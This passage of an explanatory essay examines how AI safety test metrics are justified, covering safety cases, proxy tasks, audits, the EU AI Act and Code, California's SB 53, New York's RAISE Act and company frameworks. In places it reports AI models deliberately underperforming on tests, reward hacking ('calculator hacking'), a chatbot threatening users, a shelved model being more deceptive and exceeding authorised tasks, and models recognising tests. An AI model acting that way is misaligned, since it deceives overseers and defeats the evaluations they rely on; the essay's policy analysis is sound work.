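They are less useful for deciding who should lose when the evidence is unclear, which depends more on how bad each of the two mistakes would be. For a mass-casualty attack, one mistake would be much worse than the other.

Such a justification usually takes the form of a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, that the model would behave well even if it could cause harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. A low score on a capability test supports only the first argument. As models improve, developers have to move to the other arguments, which need different metrics.

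### Declaring the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers who rely on tests publish the assumptions that connect those tests to safety, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. This is narrower than a full account of the risk. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that the evaluators have considered every relevant way it could cause harm, that the test tasks are good proxies for the dangerous ones, and that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. Forecasts about future models require further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does.

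The assumption about stand-ins, or proxy tasks, is easy to state precisely. Let $D$ mean that a model can do the dangerous task and $P$ that it can do the proxy task. Then

$$(D\Rightarrow P)\quad\text{is equivalent to}\quad(\neg P\Rightarrow\neg D)$$

A developer wants to conclude that a model which fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task. That conclusion holds only if every model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy task.

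Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't break into company networks. It assumes that an intruder has to exploit a software flaw, so it tests whether the model can write exploits, and the model fails. But the model is good at finding exposed systems and trying default passwords, which is how some of the ARTEX attackers got in during the autumn of 2026. The assumption is false because the model can break into networks without being able to write exploits.

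An imperfect proxy can still provide evidence. If 10% of dangerous models would fail the exploit test, compared with 80% of harmless ones, a failure cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to an eighth of what they were. Even odds become 1 to 8, or about an 11% chance. That is useful, but Kaur's rule requires much lower odds, 1 to 100, when a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a delay.

Publishing the assumption behind a metric would let critics challenge it. A security consultant would probably object at once to the claim that intruders always need a working exploit, but would have much less to object to if shown only a low exploit score.

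Although the proposal requires a narrower written justification from developers, Barnett and Thiergart still want development to stop if reviewers find the justifications inadequate. They also think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for AI systems acting on their own, which might find methods no human would think of or deliberately do badly on tests. Their rule would probably halt work on the most capable models if it were applied strictly to those risks.

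### Whether anyone could meet the burden

Critics of placing the burden of proof on developers say it would amount to a ban, because nobody knows what proof that an advanced model is safe would look like. How far this is true depends on the harm and the standard of proof. About a thousand prompts can be enough to test for a failure rate of 1%, even under the demanding standard above. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, Kaur's figure is about 921,000 prompts, well beyond the 100,000 that the paper treats as feasible.

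Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. If a team can get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 9, and three independent failures divide them by 729. But if the team can also get harmful output from 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one failure was in the first case. Estimating these rates requires a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but hardly ever report how often their tests detect the ability.

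A developer can also fall back on comparing its model with an existing one, although *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) would require it to justify the choice of comparator. The objection that requiring developers to justify their metrics is a disguised ban is therefore weak for common failures and for abilities that testers can reliably bring out. It is much stronger for loss of control, because nobody has a positive control, meaning a known case of actual loss of control that the metric should detect.

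A burden of proof with no stated standard may be worse than a strict one. Ball (2026), in *What Should Be Done*, describes a period in June 2026 when the US government was in effect deciding which leading models companies could release. Nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to show, so the officials were always going to say no. Ball, a former White House staffer, adds that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on the market, so every week of delay is expensive.

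Small companies would find it harder to meet this burden. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, holds that companies should be responsible for proving that their systems work as claimed, but notes a concern that compulsory certification before release could protect established firms from competition. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million, would add 0.2% to a $1 billion development budget and 19% to a $10 million one. Limiting the duty to high-risk systems, as *Affirmative safety* does, spares most small companies.

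The developer of a highly capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, isn't exempt from the burden of justifying its metrics. That developer can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it later, so it can make fewer arguments in a safety case. Its heavier burden partly reflects a difference in risk, since a mistake about such a model is much harder to undo.

Another objection is that developers will choose metrics that make them look good. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that laws tend to require evaluation without specifying metrics, which leaves the choice to providers. A model with an even chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 97% chance of passing at least one, and its developer could report only a test it passed.

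The unit of counting also matters. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, for which the company reported four flagged prompts out of 328. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't work out the share of harmful answers, which is closer to what users experience.

*Measurement Without Validity* treats a benchmark result as incomplete unless the people reporting it justify their choice of metric. Requiring this justification would expose some selective reporting, but developers can only choose from benchmarks that exist. The same paper cites an analysis of nearly 195,000 benchmark questions that found none covering the evasion of human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

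### Waiting for evidence of harm

The opposite approach is to make governments show that a risk is real before they restrict AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) finds versions of this approach in several recent debates. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". This caution is reasonable, because a burdensome rule against an imaginary risk does harm.

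Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no record of a disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, but nine successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because the documents could help someone sue. A regulator that has to prove harm may therefore need evidence that companies hold or have avoided creating.

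The paper compares calls for more evidence about AI with those of the tobacco industry's defenders, one of whom told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that such calls can be a delaying tactic, but not that they are one here. Tobacco turned out to be dangerous, and people are less likely to remember cases where a demand for evidence prevented a bad rule. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 researchers didn't disclose their ties to AI companies. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't make the researchers' argument wrong.

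The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, such as registering models and reporting incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Few of their 15 proposals look like the highly committal kind that worries Bommasani's group.

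Process rules require developers to produce evidence, but governments must still justify any restriction. Critics fear that regulators would use this evidence to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is the point of evidence-based policy. It is still disputed whether a developer that fails a process duty should face a substantive penalty, as Barnett and Thiergart propose.

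### Dividing the work

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information, including internal risk assessments and versions of models without safeguards. Auditors would define their own metrics instead of accepting the company's. They would also check that tests measure what they are meant to measure and resemble real use. This deals with flattering metrics better than a reporting rule could, because the developer no longer chooses the metrics alone.

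If a developer refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do. The auditor then rules against the developer in an unclear case when the developer caused the lack of clarity. That seems fairer than ruling against it in every unclear case, including those in which nobody could have found out more.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches current best practice, and they recommend the next one as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so even a good audit means taking some of the company's statements on trust.

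An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want other ways of paying auditors, and an oversight body like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. There are also no generally accepted criteria for a sufficient audit, and companies could learn to satisfy any fixed criteria without becoming safer.

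An oversight body could test auditors directly by giving them a set of models, some with planted flaws, and counting how many flaws they find. *Affirmative safety* suggests a similar test for tools that examine a model's internal reasoning. Developers would have to pick out the deceptive models from a group, perhaps of 100, using only cases in which all the models behave identically.

Neither developers nor auditors have the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives that decision to the state, which would also need enough expertise to check companies' claims. Regulators should then have to justify their thresholds as openly as developers justify their scores. The limit of 1 in 100,000 in *Affirmative safety*, for example, does not specify a time period. If it were an annual limit and ten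 developers each just met it, the combined risk over ten years would be about 1 in 1,000.

Anthropic's recent proposals show how much the burden of justification can vary. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should block models that don't meet high safety standards. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a draft the company was circulating by October would require developers to test their models and have them independently evaluated, but would make the government persuade a judge before it could stop a release. The draft's approach is close to the third rule in the break-in example.

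Different parties are best placed to support different steps from a test to a decision:

| Step | Who should supply the evidence | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items to score | Developer | Auditor, by repeating the test with unpublished items |
| Score to attribute | Developer, including its assumptions | Auditor, with tests of its own choice |
| Attribute to behaviour in use | Developer for its own products, and the organisation using the model for a local setting | Auditor, using samples of real use |
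| Behaviour to harm | Government agencies with crime, health and intelligence records, along with developers' records of misuse | Independent researchers |
| Harm to threshold | Regulator | Legislature and courts |

Developers know their models best, but they usually don't know who is planning an attack, how many attempts fail or how well hospitals would cope. If they had to prove every step, they would have to guess at things a public agency might know. Mukundan and colleagues also divide the work among the provider of a system, the organisation that uses it and the assessor, and expect the assessor to justify the evidence it demands.

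They also list responses to a failed justification that are milder than a ban, such as permitting only narrower uses or asking for more evidence. In the break-in example, the regulator could let the developer offer the model to vetted customers while it runs another 900 attempts. The developer would lose some sales, and the public would face less risk than from a full release. This compromise isn't available for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies, so the case for making the developer wait until the result is clear is stronger.

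## What do laws and company policies require?

Most laws on AI safety testing let the developer choose the metric. They differ more over whether the developer must justify that choice and what happens if the justification is weak. The table compares four published sets of rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | Who picks the metric | Who must show that it fits the risk | Who checks | If the showing fails |
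|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Provider | Provider, in its technical documentation | Usually the provider, then national authorities | No lawful sale, possible fines |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models (enforcement since August 2026) | Provider | Provider, in a report to the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | No release until the provider reduces the risk, possible fines |
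| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developer | Nobody | Nobody routinely | No penalty for a poor metric, only for breaking a published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Depends on rules still to come | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Fines for breaking the Act |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets detailed testing requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for welfare benefits. *Article 9* of the Act requires providers to test these systems before selling them, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose.

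Naming the metric in advance makes it harder for a provider to run several tests and report only one that its system passes. The provider still chooses the test, though, and could try several informally before committing to one.

The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, also requires the provider to describe why its performance metrics are appropriate. In an invented example, 4% of benefit claims break the rules. An AI system that flags three quarters of those claims and 5% of the honest ones is 94.2% accurate, while a system that never flags anything is 96% accurate. The accuracy figure also doesn't show that 62% of the first system's flags fall on honest people. A provider that reported only accuracy would have to explain in writing why that was the right measure, and an inspector could challenge the explanation.

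But Annex IV requires only a description, with no supporting evidence, so a provider could write something plausible without ever comparing its scores with what happened to claimants. The documentation must also include a plan for monitoring the system after sale, so the records needed for that comparison may exist.

Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who decides. In practice the provider judges first, because most providers of high-risk systems can certify their own compliance. The Act doesn't give them a numerical target. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and tells the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which is much less than checking that a benchmark tracks harm.

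These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason it gives is that the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply are late. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

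Since 2 December 2026, the same EU amendments have banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. According to the amendments' explanatory text, adequate safeguards "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output.

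A provider would probably include a refusal rate in that demonstration. Legislators set no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". The provider must account for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, so a rate measured on single, plain requests would be weak evidence.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which mostly means the largest ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how these providers can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. But the European Commission has told signatories that it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office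 gained the power to enforce the duties, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Unlike the two American state laws, the Code explicitly requires a risk model. Signatories must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they write scenarios, trace the pathways by which the model could cause the harm, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" rather than a figure like those Murray and colleagues produced for cybercrime. Even without numbers, a reviewer can use the written pathways to check whether a test covers a step that matters.

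The Code also requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning the results are accurate within the test setting, and external validity, meaning they can stand in for the model's behaviour outside it. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the evaluations. Signatories can show internal validity with large enough samples, significance tests and measures to keep test items out of training data. These standards are demanding, since few of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used significance tests.

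The standard for external validity is easier to meet. A signatory may be able to show external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world and how varied the environment is. But describing the differences doesn't show how much they matter. OpenAI learned how badly it had underestimated calculator hacking only by measuring how often it happened in real use.

Testers must work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, which is often longer than companies have between finishing a model and releasing it. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider looks for qualified ones and can't find any, or the model counts as "similarly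 safe or safer" than one already assessed.

To qualify for that second exemption, a model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. If both models get every item right, the new model meets this condition even if it is much more capable. Nearly saturated tests similarly failed to show Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in developing exploits. The Code has other conditions that should prevent such a model from qualifying, including that the benchmarks be state of the art and that the provider have no reasonable grounds to think the new model is riskier. But the provider applies those conditions itself, before any outside evaluator is involved.

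### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Signatories set their own limits. For each of the four main risks, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must then justify how using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. CSET points out that because providers must choose the level of risk they will accept in advance, they can't adjust it freely when a release is due. They can still revise their frameworks, but must record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of confirming the change.

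Each limit needs a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring predictive validity. Suppose a provider decides that a model may assist with violent wrongdoing in at most 10 of every 100,000 replies, and its past forecasts have been too low by up to a factor of five. If it based its margin on that record, it would not release a model with a forecast above 2 per 100,000. A provider that had never compared its forecasts with outcomes wouldn't know how large a margin it needed.

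A signatory that can't conclude that the risks are acceptable must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory therefore has the burden of proof, but it is also the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable, because it doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model.

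The Office can review that verdict. According to Help Net Security, it can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, though the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

Outsiders may learn much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, only where publication is necessary to deal with the risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information. A company could therefore give the AI Office an excellent argument for a threshold without independent researchers ever getting the chance to criticise that argument.

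### California and New York

California's SB 53 relies on publication. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In an analysis, the California State Assembly calls the law's approach very light-touch.

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model above a certain size and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows that these companies must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. They don't have to justify their initial thresholds or show that any threshold is sound. If they materially change the framework, such as by moving a threshold, they must publish a justification within 30 days.

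The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't specify how likely the harm must be for the risk to count as "material", so one company could ignore a 1% risk that another treated as serious.

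The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer therefore can't use the exclusion by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, which prevents one version of the moving-baseline problem.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's sales. The rule also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A court can tell whether a company kept a promise to add extra safeguards to any model that succeeds in more than 5% of simulated break-ins, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "manage cyber risk appropriately."

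The statute explicitly places a burden of proof on developers when an employee claims to have been punished for reporting a danger. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The statute sets no comparable burden for claims that a model is safe.

SB 53 could produce some evidence about whether safety metrics work. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or disclose them to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state will publish yearly summaries from January 2027, but it will anonymise and combine the reports, so researchers probably won't be able to match an incident to a model's test scores.

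New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that brought the two laws closer, because she thought the original's broad duties were not specific enough. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the Act's starting date as 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

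The main difference is that New York will have a regulator that can write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. It won't be clear how far the regulator can use those powers to make developers justify their thresholds until it tries to do so.

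### Federal access, a draft bill and NIST

The federal government has a process for reviewing leading AI models but no public metric for judging them. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

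In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests officials use, what result would satisfy them, or whether anyone has checked that the tests track harm. Officially, a company loses nothing by declining to take part, but the events of June give it a reason to cooperate.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, has no legal force. It would let the government block a model's release, but this power would be hard to use because the government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The Next Web reported that the draft's independent evaluators would not need a licence.

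A capability test alone could hardly show that, because it doesn't reveal who intends to misuse a model or how soon. Intelligence agencies might have such evidence about a known group, but not about an attacker they haven't identified. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year would also be hard to call imminent, although that risk is far above what the UK's nuclear industry accepts. The draft would override some state laws too, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

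NIST, the US standards agency, deals with validation more directly, but only in voluntary guidance. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations regularly reassess whether their metrics are appropriate and evaluate how well their testing methods work. It also recommends that they document the risks they can't measure and the limits on applying results beyond the conditions in which they developed the system. NIST doesn't check whether organisations follow this advice. SB 53 could give it some indirect force, because large developers must describe how they incorporate national standards into their own frameworks and then follow those frameworks.

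### Training compute as a legal metric

Legislators have chosen one metric themselves, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It determines which models the strictest rules cover.

| Law | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The model counts as a frontier model |
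| New York's RAISE Act, original version | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs | The model counted as a frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | California's definition | The model counts as a frontier model |

The EU uses compute to approximate a model's capabilities and presumes that large models pose systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, who can avoid the extra duties by showing that a particular model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size. California's legislators wanted to cover the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The final version of New York's law adopted California's approach to which models are covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

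Compute has practical advantages over a benchmark. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and can't change it by training a model on the test. It also doesn't saturate the way benchmark scores do. But compute doesn't measure what a model learned, and better methods reduce the amount needed for a given ability. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year, and the requirement falls by 80% each year. Next year the ability will take 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold, and the year after that it will take 8 × 10²⁴, which is also below the EU's.

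On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Kaplan counts operations as California's SB 53 does, those models aren't "frontier models" under that law. It wouldn't require Anthropic to apply its framework to them or publish transparency reports about them, although Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. The EU's lower threshold would still cover any that used more than 10²⁵ operations.

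Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders can't reliably tell which models the law covers. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can know in advance that a definition applies to them, how simple it is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it was applied correctly. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

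Laws use compute only to decide who must carry out a fuller assessment, so it can be useful even though it doesn't measure risk. Missing a dangerous model, which nobody would then have to assess, is worse than requiring some paperwork for a harmless one. That argues for a low threshold, or for covering every major release from a company above a certain revenue. The second option would have kept this year's Claude models within California's law, but would miss a small company that trained a very capable model cheaply. The EU can adjust its threshold, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that it may change.

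### How companies justify their thresholds

Because the laws leave thresholds to developers, much depends on the companies' own frameworks. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the clearest account of how a company chose its thresholds. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets "critical capability levels" at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. This ties each threshold to a risk model, but the framework doesn't estimate how likely the harm becomes once a model reaches the threshold.

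OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* explains why the company tracks some dangers and not others. Among other criteria, a danger must be plausible, measurable and severe, meaning it could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, which keeps the baseline fixed. However, the framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements under certain conditions if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

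Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 to rely more on regular risk reports. In these reports, the company explains how it reached an overall judgement of risk from a model's capabilities, the main threats and its safeguards. This format suits conflicting evidence and gives critics an argument to examine instead of just a score. It also leaves more to the company's judgement, so outsiders may find it harder to predict which result would stop a release.

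All three companies give better reasons for the capabilities they chose than for the exact point at which they act. They still have to translate "meaningful" help to novices into a test score, and these documents don't show that one cut-off predicts harm better than another. The EU's Code goes further by requiring signatories to justify how their tiers keep the risk acceptable.

A developer may give up a release because of its own metrics even when no law sets the standard, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

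This is evidence that OpenAI takes these metrics seriously, but not that the metrics are valid. Nobody knows how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and a better result for that model could mean that it behaves better or that it recognises tests better. Comparing its forecast rates of deception with the rates in real conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

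The laws don't guarantee that outsiders will see the evidence behind a decision to shelve a model. SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, and the Code requires a report to the AI Office before a model goes on the market. A developer that shelves a model can keep its failed tests private, so the public record will contain mostly the results that allowed a release.
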